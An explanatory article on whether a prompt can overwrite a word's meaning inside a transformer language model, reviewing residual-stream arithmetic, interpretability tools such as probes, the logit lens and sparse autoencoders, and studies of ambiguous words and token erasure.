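# Can context overwrite a word's meaning inside a large language model?

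## What would it mean to overwrite a word's meaning?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Nearly all of today's models are transformers, a design from 2017 that represents each word in the text as a vector, or list of numbers. A word's vector starts out the same wherever the word appears. The model's layers then change it based on the preceding text, which lets the model represent "bank" differently in "river bank" and "savings bank".

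Sometimes a prompt gives a word a meaning it did not have in the training data. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, imagine telling a model about a newly announced product called strawberry. The word then has a familiar meaning from training, the fruit, and a context meaning from the prompt, the product. The prompt will certainly change the vector for "strawberry", but it is uncertain whether any of the fruit meaning will remain in the vector and whether that would affect the model's answer.

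### How a transformer handles a word

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, which write text from left to right. They process text as tokens. A common word is often a single token, while rarer words are split into several. During training, the model learns a table with one starting vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. If we treat "strawberry" as one token, it has the same embedding in a recipe as in a product announcement. Each vector contains hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

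From there on the model keeps one running vector per token position, and each layer adds to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part makes one addition. After two layers the vector at a position is

h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where h₀ is the embedding, a₁ and a₂ are the outputs of the attention parts, and m₁ and m₂ are the outputs of the feed-forward parts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of neural networks, write the same sum for any number of layers. The embedding never drops out of it. Each later term does depend on what the stream held when the layer read it, so the contributions are not independent of one another, but they still add up.

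Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains many heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key of every position it may draw on, divides by a constant, and uses the softmax function to convert the results into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values with those weights, maps the average back to the full size of the stream, and adds it to the stream at the current position. In "a new product called strawberry", a head at "strawberry" could put most of its weight on "product" and so add information about products to the vector for "strawberry".

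Feed-forward layers, or MLPs, process each position separately. They expand the position's vector into a larger space, apply a nonlinear function, and compress the result back to the original size. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mainly routes information, while feed-forward layers transform it and often recall facts.

Before either part reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales its copy of the vector to a standard size. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their equations because most of it folds into neighbouring weights and the rest is a varying scale factor. The omission is reasonable for their purposes, but the scale factor affects how strongly an old meaning still influences each part.

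Decoder-only models also use a causal mask, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes heads at position i as reading from positions j ≤ i, and feed-forward layers as reading position i alone. A definition that comes after a word therefore cannot change the vector already computed for that word. The mask also saves computation when the model generates text one token at a time. Because later tokens cannot alter earlier positions, the software stores those positions' keys and values and reuses them for each new token. The keys and values computed for "strawberry" when the model first processes it stay the same for the rest of the answer.

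An output matrix called the unembedding converts the last layer's vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The weights stay fixed throughout, so a prompt can't change the embedding table, and "strawberry" starts from the same vector in every new conversation. Any overwriting has to happen in the activations, the vectors the model computes during a forward pass, and it lasts only while the text that caused it remains in the context.

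### Removal, addition and behavioural override

The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes each layer as adding to the stream "rather than completely overwriting it", so that the stream works as a shared memory. But Elhage and colleagues point out that a layer can still delete information by reading what is there and adding its negative. Unless a layer does this, the information persists in its part of the stream.

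"Overwriting" is also a loose word. In the strict sense, it means removal, where information about the fruit leaves the vector. To show this, a researcher needs a method of reading the vector that detects the fruit meaning at an early layer but not at a late one, and some assurance that the method didn't fail just because the format had changed. A milder sense is addition, where a layer writes the product meaning into the vector and the fruit meaning stays. The evidence for addition is that both meanings are readable at the same layer and position. Behavioural override concerns only the output. If the model is asked whether strawberry needs watering and answers that it is a product, the output follows the context meaning, whatever the vectors still contain.

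A model can act on a word's new meaning even if the old one is still encoded in the word's vector, since later layers may respond more strongly to the product meaning than to the fruit meaning. A changed vector also does not guarantee a changed answer. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models often cannot flexibly use the representations they form from a prompt.

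A toy vector of two numbers shows the difference between adding a meaning and removing one. The first number measures how strongly the vector points to the fruit, and the second how strongly it points to the product. The embedding of "strawberry" is (3, 0). A layer adds (0, 4), so the stream now holds (3, 4). The fruit reading is still 3, but the vector has turned considerably. Its length is now √(9 + 16) = 5, and the cosine of the angle between the old and new vectors is 9 / (3 × 5) = 0.6, where 1 would mean no turn and 0 a right angle. Scaling the new vector to length one gives (0.6, 0.8), which shrinks the fruit reading but keeps its proportion to the product reading. To remove the fruit reading as well as add the product, the layer has to add (−3, 4), which leaves (0, 4).

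| The layer adds | Stream afterwards | Fruit reading | Cosine with (3, 0) | Scaled to length one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | (3, 4) | 3 | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 40) | (3, 40) | 3 | 0.07 | (0.07, 1.00) |
| (−3, 4) | (0, 4) | 0 | 0 | (0, 1) |

The case of (0, 40) is awkward because no layer deleted the fruit value, which is still 3 in the stream. But a later layer receives the normalised vector, in which that value has shrunk to 0.07. A sensitive enough layer would recover it, but one whose weights suit values near 1 might respond as if it were gone. A large enough addition can therefore have much the same effect on later layers as a removal.

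The toy also assumes that meanings lie along directions and that these directions are at right angles. Barez and colleagues treat the first assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis, as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. The second is also doubtful, because if a model encodes more features than its vectors have dimensions, as many researchers suspect, some directions must overlap. In that case, writing "product" can strengthen or weaken the fruit reading without any deletion mechanism.

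Models do seem to delete some information. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in feed-forward neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights, and in attention heads that attend mostly to the present token and write back something like the negative of what they read. A possible reason is that the stream has limited space. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 layers' worth of neurons, or 100 for every dimension, have had to share that space. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) identified heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently remove the output of earlier heads. This undermines any method that credits a head with the direct effect of its output on the final scores, because later heads may have removed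 that output. But a four-layer model is tiny, and the erased output need not have anything to do with a word's familiar meaning, so this result doesn't show how often models delete meanings.

There is also a sense in which no information about the prompt is lost. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in decoder-only transformers two different prompts almost surely yield different vectors at the last position. The squared distance between the two vectors is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first case by giving weights for which the vectors differ, then show that gradient descent does not move a randomly initialised model into that zero-volume set. They also found no two prompts with the same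 vector in billions of comparisons across six models. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a whole prompt from the vectors of one layer. It rebuilds the prompt one token at a time, trying candidates after the text recovered so far until one reproduces the next vector.

Replacing "strawberry" with "table" at the end of the product announcement changes the final vector, if only in remote decimal places. Unless the arithmetic is deliberately coarse, information about which word was there never strictly disappears, and anyone who can recover the word can look up its fruit meaning. It is less clear whether anything inside the model can do so. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) identifies efficient computation as the difficulty in recovering the word, and a transformer layer does nothing like SIPIT's search through the vocabulary. A claim that context has removed the fruit meaning therefore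 has to specify whether a simple classifier can no longer detect it or the following layers can no longer respond to it, and has to be supported by a good test of that classifier or those layers.

### What the instruments can and cannot show

Researchers usually look for information in activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from them. One could train a probe on the vectors of many fruits and non-fruits, then apply it to "strawberry" after the product announcement. If the probe still classifies it as a fruit, the vector contains that information in a form the probe can use. This result is weaker evidence when the probe is powerful, because the probe could have learned which tokens name fruits and recognised the token. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend simple probes, together with a control that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019: train the same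 probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real ones. Scores of 95 per cent on real labels and 90 per cent on random ones would be little evidence that the activations encode the property.

A probe can also fail when the information is present, because the vector may encode it in a form too complicated for the probe to detect. Even a well-controlled success doesn't show that any later layer uses what the probe found. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later part of the model accesses.

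Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it measures how far a vector has turned. The step from (3, 0) to (3, 4) has a distance of 0.4. Cosine distance cannot reliably distinguish a large addition from a deletion. From (3, 0), the distance is 0.93 to (3, 40) and 1 to (0, 4), but only the second step removes the fruit meaning.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Researchers usually plot the first two to picture data that has thousands of dimensions. But the amount of variation along a direction doesn't show how important that direction is. Suppose that across many words the familiar coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and the context coordinate, independent of it, has a standard deviation of 4. The context coordinate then accounts for 16/17 of the variance, about 94 per cent,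 and a plot along the first component would suggest that the familiar meanings had vanished. Park and colleagues found the opposite with the days of the week, where a new arrangement appeared only in the third and fourth components. They acknowledge that PCA plots can mislead, and they support theirs with a separate measure and a preliminary intervention. In benchmarks that Barez and colleagues cite, PCA was worse than most alternatives at detecting concepts.

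The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to a middle-layer vector, as if the vector came from the last layer, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. If the output row for "fruit" were (1, 0) and the row for "product" (0, 1), the vector (3, 4) would score 3 for "fruit" and 4 for "product". Someone who looked only at the top token would conclude that "product" had replaced "fruit", even though "fruit" was a close second. Middle layers may also store information in a format that the output matrix doesn't decode well, so a word's absence from the list is weak evidence that its meaning is absent from the vector.

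A sparse autoencoder is meant to find concepts without a list drawn up in advance. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a combination of a few of them. Ideally it would break (3, 4) into a fruit feature at strength 3 and a product feature at strength 4. But several different dictionaries can fit the same activations. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features recur when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. Features can also fail to fire where they should. For example, a feature for words beginning with "s" may stay off for "short" because a more specific "short" feature has absorbed part of its direction. So if a fruit feature stops firing after the product announcement, the cause might be a quirk of the dictionary, and the fruit meaning might still be present in the activation.

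The methods so far only inspect activations, but researchers have to change them to find out what the model uses. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another and measures how much the output changes. For example, researchers could take the vector for "strawberry" from a recipe, insert it at the same layer into the run on the product announcement, and check whether the model's answers treat the strawberry as a fruit again. If they do, the vector at that place carried information that the answer depended on. Researchers can also copy only the component along a probe's direction, which tests the fruit meaning separately from the rest of the vector. But they have to choose the layer and position, and finding no effect at one place doesn't rule out an effect at another.

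Ablation takes information out without putting in anything specific from another run. Researchers may set an activation to zero or to its average, or remove a single direction from it. In amnesic probing they train a probe, take its direction w, and replace the activation h with

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which strips out whatever lies along w. With w = (1, 0), the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). This imposes from outside the removal that the model may or may not perform by itself. If the output then changes, the fruit reading was probably doing some work, although erasure can damage neighbouring information and so exaggerate the effect. If nothing changes, the fruit may have been idle, or a second copy elsewhere may have taken over. Barez and colleagues warn against reading an unchanged output as proof of disuse.

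### A stable core, or a role among other words

Experiments on overwriting also depend on assumptions about what a word's meaning is. On one view, a word has a stable core of meaning that each context modifies. On another, which philosophers call conceptual role semantics, a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words, such as what follows from it and what it goes with. Park and colleagues cite the philosophers Gilbert Harman and Ned Block for this kind of view, which inspired their graph-tracing experiment. In that experiment, sequences of words give familiar nouns new neighbours.

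What counts as overwriting depends on which view of meaning we choose. If a word's meaning is its role, it is enough for the words' vectors to take on the new relations to one another, even if a trace of the fruit meaning remains. If meaning is a modified core, that trace matters, and the same measurement could count as only adding a new meaning to the old one.

Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, assumes for the sake of argument that transformers interpret sentences and asks which theory of meaning they implement. Philosophers of language disagree about how far context determines what a sentence says. For example, if someone paints a plant's brown leaves green, "The leaves are green" is true on some occasions and not on others. Contextualists hold that every sentence is open to such shifts, and that they often occur without the words' standing meanings requiring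 them. They call this modulation, and distinguish it from the way context works with a word like "I", whose standing meaning requires the context to supply a speaker. Radical contextualists add that a word's standing meaning is never in the right form to be part of what a speaker says. Semantic minimalists hold that words do have suitable standing meanings and that sentences have a literal content, even if speakers often convey something else.

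Grindrod argues that transformers take something from both camps. Attention can modify any token's vector in whatever way training has favoured, without anything in the embedding requiring it, and practically no vector stays unmodified, so modulation happens everywhere. But the embedding has the same format as the later vectors, and it carries meaning before any context arrives. In BERT, an older transformer from Google, the nearest neighbours of the embedding for "horse" are "horses", with a similarity of 0.68, then "dog", "cattle" and "cow", with "bike" a little further down. Grindrod also cites a study that replaced a transformer's embeddings with vectors from Word2vec, a method that ignores the surrounding sentence, without losing accuracy on a document classification task. The standing meaning is therefore not a defective fragment, which favours the minimalists. But whole sentences lack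 the fixed meaning that minimalists want, since the vectors for "Birds fly" change when a sentence about London precedes it.

The argument is persuasive that context changes a word's vector, but it gives less reason to think the old content is lost. In Grindrod's simplified account, attention replaces each word's vector with a new one, whereas in the residual stream the embedding remains a term in the sum. A vector that always changes may still keep all its old content, as (3, 4) does.

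Grindrod also considers polysemy, where one word has several related senses, like "book" for the object and for the text. Some theories list the senses separately, some derive them all from a single core, and others spread a word's uses over a region of continuous space with no privileged point. On Grindrod's reading, a transformer has both a core, in the embedding, and a continuous space, where each use has its own point. Oddly, this treats homonyms, which are words with unrelated meanings but the same spelling, in the same way as polysemous words. BERT has one embedding for "rock", and its neighbours include "stone" (0.46), "boulder" and "cliff" along with "pop" (0.37) and "punk" (0.34). When a sentence about a concert makes it clear that "rock" means the music, the geological part of that vector may remain or be removed. Grindrod knows of no evidence that decides between these possibilities,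 and leaves open whether attention "removes, adds or modifies" what the embedding contains.

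## How does a model settle which sense of an ambiguous word is meant?

Ordinary ambiguous words are the simplest case of context changing a meaning, because the model has learned both senses in training and the context only has to select one. The model usually distinguishes "bank" the lender from "bank" the riverside by the last layer. Researchers have mapped the layers where this happens fairly well, but they have studied much less what happens to the sense that the context rules out.

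### Varying with context is not the same as having senses

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's vector varies from sentence to sentence in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older network that is not a transformer. For each word, Ethayarajh calculated the average cosine similarity between its vectors in different sentences, then subtracted the average similarity of random words at the same layer. This correction was needed because the vectors in such models crowd into a narrow cone, so even unrelated words have similar vectors. In GPT-2's last layer, two random words have a cosine similarity of almost 1. In all three models the corrected similarity fell with depth, and in GPT-2's last layer two uses of the same word were barely more alike than two random words.

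A word's vector seems to vary because the word appears in varied contexts, whether or not it is ambiguous. The words that varied most included "the", "of" and "to", which have hardly any senses, so this variation doesn't by itself show that the upper layers sort words into senses. A large distance between "bank" meaning a riverside and "bank" meaning a lender is therefore weak evidence that the model distinguishes the two senses, unless two uses in the same sense lie closer together.

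In *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024) tested how well the vectors in Meta's Llama 2 distinguish a word's senses. Their test set, Word in Context, has 1,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, and the task is to decide whether the word means the same in both. At each layer, they answered "same" if the cosine similarity of the word's two vectors exceeded a threshold tuned on other pairs. Guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, and people score about 80. Llama 2 peaked at 63.6 per cent at layer 11 of 32, and its accuracy then declined towards the final layer but stayed above chance. BERT's large version did best at layer 22 of 24.

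Liu and colleagues attribute the contrast to what each model learns to do. BERT learns to restore hidden words, so its vector for a position has to stay informative about the word there. Llama 2 learns to predict the next token, so its vector at "bank" has to become a forecast of the token after it. On their account, lower layers determine the current word's meaning and higher layers predict the next token.

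### The cue has to come first

Some of Llama 2's errors occurred simply because the causal mask hides the words that come after the ambiguous one. In "the bank of the river", only "the" comes before "bank", so the vector for "bank" is exactly the same as in "the bank to save money". Liu and colleagues got round this by writing each sentence twice and reading the vector at the ambiguous word's second occurrence, where the whole first copy was available. This raised accuracy to 68.1 per cent, at layer 8. When they instead asked the model what the word meant "in one word" and read the vector at the closing colon, accuracy was 72.7 per cent, at layer 21. So Llama 2 can distinguish more senses than its vectors for the ambiguous words suggest.

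Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, used only phrases in which the cue to the noun's meaning comes before the noun, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They studied Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many stages of training, and looked for attention heads that link the noun to its cue. In the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, when the model processed "lamb", one head in layer 3 put an average of 76% of its attention on the cue. This head's attention to cues grew during training at about the same time as the model's ability to separate senses. Disabling the heads they identified made the models worse at separating senses, especially the smallest one.

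These heads are not general sense detectors. Rivière and Trott moved the cue away from the noun, as in "gaseous kind of atmosphere", and also tried verbs instead of adjectives as cues. The small model's heads performed poorly after such changes, while a model with 410 million parameters had several heads that performed well. The experiments show how a cue such as "marinated" can reach the vector for "lamb", but not whether any information about the animal is removed from that vector.

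### Senses that separate and then draw closer

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared changes in an ambiguous word's vectors with changes in the model's predictions. They used GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters, 12 layers), Meta's Llama-3.2-3B (3 billion, 28 layers) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion, 64 layers). They started with 190 pairs of contexts for homonyms such as "bank" and 97 for words such as "mouse", whose newer sense grew out of an older one. A language model drafted the sentences and the researchers edited them. They kept a pair only if the model being tested predicted clearly different next tokens in the two contexts. Depending on the model, this left 156 to 167 pairs for homonyms and 86 to 94 for words like "mouse".

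At every layer, they measured the cosine distance between the ambiguous word's vectors in the two sentences. They also used the logit lens to turn each vector into a next-token prediction, and compared the predictions by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows without limit as they differ more.

In all three models, the distance between the vectors peaked in the middle layers and then fell. For Qwen's homonyms, the median was 0.38 in early layers, 0.63 in middle layers and 0.42 in late ones, although it jumped again in the last layer. The KL divergence kept rising and was greatest in the late layers, so the predictions made from the two vectors for "bank" became less alike even as the vectors became more alike. Words like "mouse" gave nearly the same curves.

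To test causation, they used activation patching to swap the ambiguous word's vector between the two sentences, one layer at a time. The word had to be at the same position in both sentences, and only 66 to 86 homonym pairs and 25 to 36 pairs of the other kind passed the checks. They counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens after the swap were also among the ten most likely in the sentence the vector came from. The overlap was about 95 per cent for swaps in late layers. The table gives the results for homonyms, with a range where the two directions of the swap differed. The distances are means for GPT-2 and medians for the other two models.

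| Model | Layers | Cosine distance | Overlap after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | early | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| | middle | 0.22 | 0.77–0.79 |
| | late | 0.17 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | early | 0.48 | 0.28–0.34 |
| | middle | 0.55 | 0.73–0.78 |
| | late | 0.48 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | early | 0.38 | 0.23–0.24 |
| | middle | 0.63 | 0.66–0.69 |
| | late | 0.42 | 0.95 |

Scott and colleagues conclude that the models keep the senses distinct through the last layer, but in a form that cosine distance captures poorly. Based on this result, Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) warn in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* against looking for sense separation only in the last layer.

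### Do the sentences test sense at all?

Scott and colleagues give "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" as example sentences for the swap test. The sentences are identical up to and including "bank", so the vectors for "bank" are the same at every layer. The cosine distance between them is 0, the next-token predictions are the same, and swapping the vectors changes nothing.

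The stimulus lists published with the study do not include this example and contain better ones. For "bank", the swap list has "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money", where the cue comes before the target word. In every swap pair that passed the checks, the words before the target differ between the two sentences. Two candidate pairs with the same words before the target, for "viral" and "follow", failed the checks for every model.

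The list for the layer-by-layer measurements is weaker. At least three pairs have identical openings: "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", a similar pair for "cast", and "The crane waded" and "The crane lifted". Scott and colleagues took these measurements at the ambiguous word, where each such pair contributes a distance of exactly 0. The pairs can only have passed the check for different predictions if that check used predictions from later in the sentence. Three pairs out of about 160 hardly move a median. The larger problem is that in many other pairs the openings differ but the cue comes after the ambiguous word. The sentences for "bank" are "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". When the model reaches "bank", it has read only "The" in one and "I need to go to the" in the other, so "river" can't have contributed to the difference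 between the vectors. The sentences for "mouse" are better, since "The cat chased the mouse" and "the batteries in my wireless mouse" both give the cue before the ambiguous word.

Scott and colleagues ran a control in Llama-3.2-3B to rule out effects of word order. They measured the distance between vectors for the same word in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The median distance was 0.22 in middle layers and 0.19 in late layers, compared with 0.55 and 0.48 for homonyms. So word order alone does not explain the homonym distances. But reordered sentences share nearly all their words, whereas the two "bank" sentences share very few. A fairer control would compare "bank" in two unrelated sentences where it means a lender both times. Those two vectors might also be far apart, given how much "the" varied in Ethayarajh's study.

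### Comparing uses of the same sense

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025) included that comparison in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*. They chose 100 homonyms, had a language model write ten sentences for each of two senses, and had linguists check the results. At every layer, they measured the angles between a word's vectors and corrected them, as Ethayarajh did, for how alike random words are. Their disambiguation score is the average similarity between uses of the same sense minus the average similarity between uses of different senses. A score of 15 means that uses of the same sense are, on average, 15 degrees closer together than uses of different senses.

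Cues that come after the ambiguous word can lower this score, but they are unlikely to produce a high one. If nothing before "bank" indicates its sense, two sentences about rivers should be no closer to each other than to a sentence about lending. The score is therefore better evidence about senses than the distance between two sentences alone.

On this measure, too, the separation rises and then falls in some decoder-only transformers, but not in all of them. In Llama-3.2-3B, which both studies tested, the score for English words peaked at 16.86 in layer 6 of 28 and then declined, apart from a smaller late peak. The three Qwen2.5 models, all smaller than the one Scott and colleagues used, peaked between layers 8 and 14 with scores of about 14 to 15. GPT-2 Small peaked at layer 9 of 12, but GPT-2 Large and XL peaked in their last layer. The peak layer can also depend on the language. For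 Chinese homonyms, Llama-3.2-3B peaked at layer 23, with a much lower score of 6.66.

DeBERTa-v3-large, a relative of BERT that can use words after the homonym, did best of the 21 models on English. It scored 25.32 with 434 million parameters, while Llama-3.1-8B, more than 18 times as large, scored 16.87. Ma and colleagues credit DeBERTa's bidirectional design. Repeating each sentence helped Llama 2, which suggests that part of the gap may come from cues that appear after the homonym, too late for Llama to use.

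Ma and colleagues also found that models separate the senses of a homonym more widely when they belong to different parts of speech, like "fly" the insect and "fly" the verb. This complicates the swap test, because the part of speech changes in well over half of the homonym pairs that passed its checks. In one pair, "arm" is a noun in "She broke her arm" and a verb in "They decided to arm the guards". Different words follow nouns and verbs for purely grammatical reasons, so the swapped vector may have changed the predictions by carrying over the information that "arm" is a verb.

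The selection rules probably made this worse. A pair had to produce clearly different next-token predictions, and several pairs of nouns with well-known double meanings failed for every model. These included "The brown bat" with "The wooden bat" and "The heavy rock" with "The loud rock". "The small mouse" with "The wireless mouse" also failed, so the swap test has no results for "mouse".

### How much can a late swap prove?

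Scott and colleagues do not state at which position they read the predictions after a swap, but they almost certainly read them at the ambiguous word, where the model uses the swapped vector to predict the next token. Swaps in late layers had the greatest effect. If the researchers had read the predictions at the end of the sentence, late swaps would have done almost nothing, because no attention step remains after the last layer to carry a vector from "bank" to a later position.

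The output matrix uses only the last layer's vector at that position, so swapping that vector must give an overlap of 100 per cent, for "bank" or any other word. After a swap a few layers earlier, the remaining layers can still change the prediction, but usually not by much. The late-layer figure of 95 per cent is therefore close to what the architecture guarantees. Scott and colleagues also report how far a swap moves the prediction from its original, divided by how far it remains from the other sentence's prediction. This ratio rises from about 0.1 in early layers to several hundred or more in late ones for the same reason, as the remaining distance shrinks to almost nothing.

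The results from the earlier layers are more informative. After early-layer swaps, the overlap was only 0.23 to 0.34, which may mean the swaps had no effect, since the checks admitted pairs whose top predictions already overlapped by up to 0.4 before any swap. The later layers could still get the original context from the preceding words, which the swap had not changed. After middle-layer swaps, the overlap was 0.66 to 0.79. By then, the vector for the ambiguous word already contained most of the contextual information needed for the next prediction, and the remaining layers did not undo the swap. A more demanding test would swap the vector for "bank" and read the prediction several words later, where the model would have to retrieve the sense from "bank" through attention.

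In another experiment, Scott and colleagues set the residual stream to zero at one layer at a time. In GPT-2 and Qwen, zeroing the early layers destroyed nearly all of the separation between the two uses. In Llama, the separation shrank by at most about 14 per cent, yet nearly all of the difference between the predictions disappeared. They found no clear architectural reason for Llama's different result. The intervention is too crude to show what happens to a sense, because zeroing the stream also deletes the word and everything else gathered up to that layer.

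### Why vectors can converge while predictions diverge

The falling distance between the two senses could mean that the model is discarding the difference between them, or only that what they share is growing faster than what separates them. Suppose a vector has one number for the river, one for the lender, and one for whatever the two uses have in common, such as being a singular noun. In a middle layer, the two vectors for "bank" are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), and their cosine distance is 0.8. By a late layer, they are (4, 0, 8) and (0, 4, 8). The distance has dropped to 0.2, although the gap between the river and lender numbers in each vector has doubled from 2 to 4. The shared part seems likely to grow faster as the model shifts from representing the current word to predicting the next one, since many of the same tokens can follow both kinds of bank.

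For each Pythia model, Rivière and Trott looked for the layer where cosine distances between uses of a word best matched people's ratings of how related the meanings were. In the 410-million-parameter model, this was the last layer, layer 24, where the distances explained 52 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Distances can shrink overall while different senses remain further apart than similar ones.

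The predictions do differ, but the steady rise in KL divergence is weaker evidence than it seems that they move further apart with depth. Scott and colleagues say they multiplied each vector by the output matrix, but they don't mention the normalisation that usually comes first. If they left it out, longer vectors gave larger scores, and vectors tend to grow longer with depth. Larger scores make both predictions more confident, which raises the divergence between them. For example, scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1) for two tokens give a KL divergence of 0.46, while (4, 0) and (0, 4) give 3.86, though both pairs are at right angles. Scott and colleagues also measured the angle between the full lists of scores, which does not depend on length. This angle kept widening with depth in GPT-2, but in Llama and Qwen it narrowed in late layers, as the angle between the vectors did.

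### Looking for a feature for each sense

In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025), Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues built PS-Eval, a test of whether sparse autoencoders have a separate feature for each sense of a word. It contains 1,112 pairs of contexts from the Word in Context collection. The two contexts in a pair share a target word, which has the same meaning in both for half of the pairs and different meanings for the other half. For each context, they found the feature most active at the target word. Ideally, this would be the same feature in both contexts if and only if the word had the same meaning in both.

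A publicly available autoencoder for GPT-2 Small achieved a modest overall accuracy of 66 per cent, where 50 is chance. Pairs with the same meaning shared a top feature 94 per cent of the time, but pairs with different meanings had different top features only 38 per cent of the time. Autoencoders for Pythia-70M and Google's Gemma 2 2B scored 51 and 52 per cent. On layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, enlarging the dictionary from 8 features per dimension to 64 raised accuracy from 60 to 67 per cent, but accuracy fell slightly at 128.

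In about 62 per cent of the pairs with different meanings, GPT-2's strongest feature was the same for both. One explanation is that this feature represents the word itself, whatever its sense, while weaker features distinguish the senses. PS-Eval would miss this because it compares only the strongest feature, a limitation that Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge.

When the top feature did change, it sometimes matched the sense. For "space" in a sentence about astronauts, the logit lens mapped the top feature to tokens such as "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". For the space between someone's teeth, a different feature gave "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". But "shuttle" also ranked sixth in the second list, which might be a trace of the unused sense or might just mean the feature is imprecise.

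Minegishi and colleagues also found that a word's different meanings were more likely to have different top features from about layer 6 of GPT-2. Within layer 4, this was more likely in the output of attention than in that of the feed-forward part or the residual stream. This would fit with attention bringing in the cue, but the measure alone can mislead because an autoencoder with random features would distinguish nearly every pair, including pairs with the same meaning. In layer 4, the attention features were indeed worse at matching uses with the same meaning.

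### Removal or a shift of weight?

None of these experiments measured the unused sense directly. Most relied on cosine distance, which cannot distinguish strengthening one sense from weakening the other, as the "strawberry" example showed. Suppose "bank" starts as (2, 2), where the numbers are the strengths of the river and lender senses. If the context adds 8 to the sense it favours, the two uses become (10, 2) and (2, 10). If it instead subtracts 1.6 from the other sense, they become (2, 0.4) and (0.4, 2). The cosine distance is about 0.62 in both cases, close to Qwen's middle-layer median, but the unused sense keeps its full strength in the first case and loses 80 per cent of it in the second.

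The indirect evidence favours the view that one sense comes to dominate without the other necessarily disappearing. Pythia's attention heads bring cues to the ambiguous word, and the strongest feature in GPT-2 usually stays the same across senses. The late fall in distance between the two uses could come from growth in what they share. A model can also predict the next word after "river bank" without deleting the financial sense, as long as the river sense has more influence on the output. Some layers may still subtract from the unused sense, so partial removal remains possible.

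A direct test would be to train one probe on unambiguous words for lending, such as "lender" and "loan", and another on words for the waterside, such as "shore". The researcher would then apply both probes to "bank" at every layer, using only sentences where the cue comes before "bank". If the lending probe responded as weakly to "river bank" as to "shore", but still detected lending in "savings bank", that would be good evidence that context removes the lending sense. A response to "river bank" that was weaker than to "savings bank" but stronger than to "shore" would suggest that context shifts weight between the senses.

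## Is the original word erased as processing goes on?

If context literally overwrote a word, the word could eventually no longer be identified from its vector. This is easier to test than the loss of a single sense, because researchers know the token at every position and can check whether a probe identifies it correctly.

### Tokens that become hard to read

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, ran this test on two 32-layer models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. For each layer, they trained linear probes on 428,000 tokens of mixed text to predict the current token, the next token, or one of the three previous tokens. They applied the probes to the last tokens of names, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars". Earlier work had found that models gather facts about a name at its last token, so the hidden state at "Wars" might also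 have stored the token "Star".

Instead, at the last token of a name, the probes quickly became worse at identifying the preceding tokens and even the token itself. Feucht and colleagues place the drop at around layer 10 and call it token erasure. The same happened with words that the model splits into several tokens. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and the probes soon can't identify any of them from the vector at "astern".

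Other tokens did not show such a sharp drop. In general text the probes lost accuracy gradually, and in names their accuracy fell much less on the first and middle tokens than on the last. When a name was a single token, the probes could almost always identify the preceding token from its vector. The sharp drop therefore seems to come from joining several tokens into one unit, so it gives little reason to expect the same for a common one-token word.

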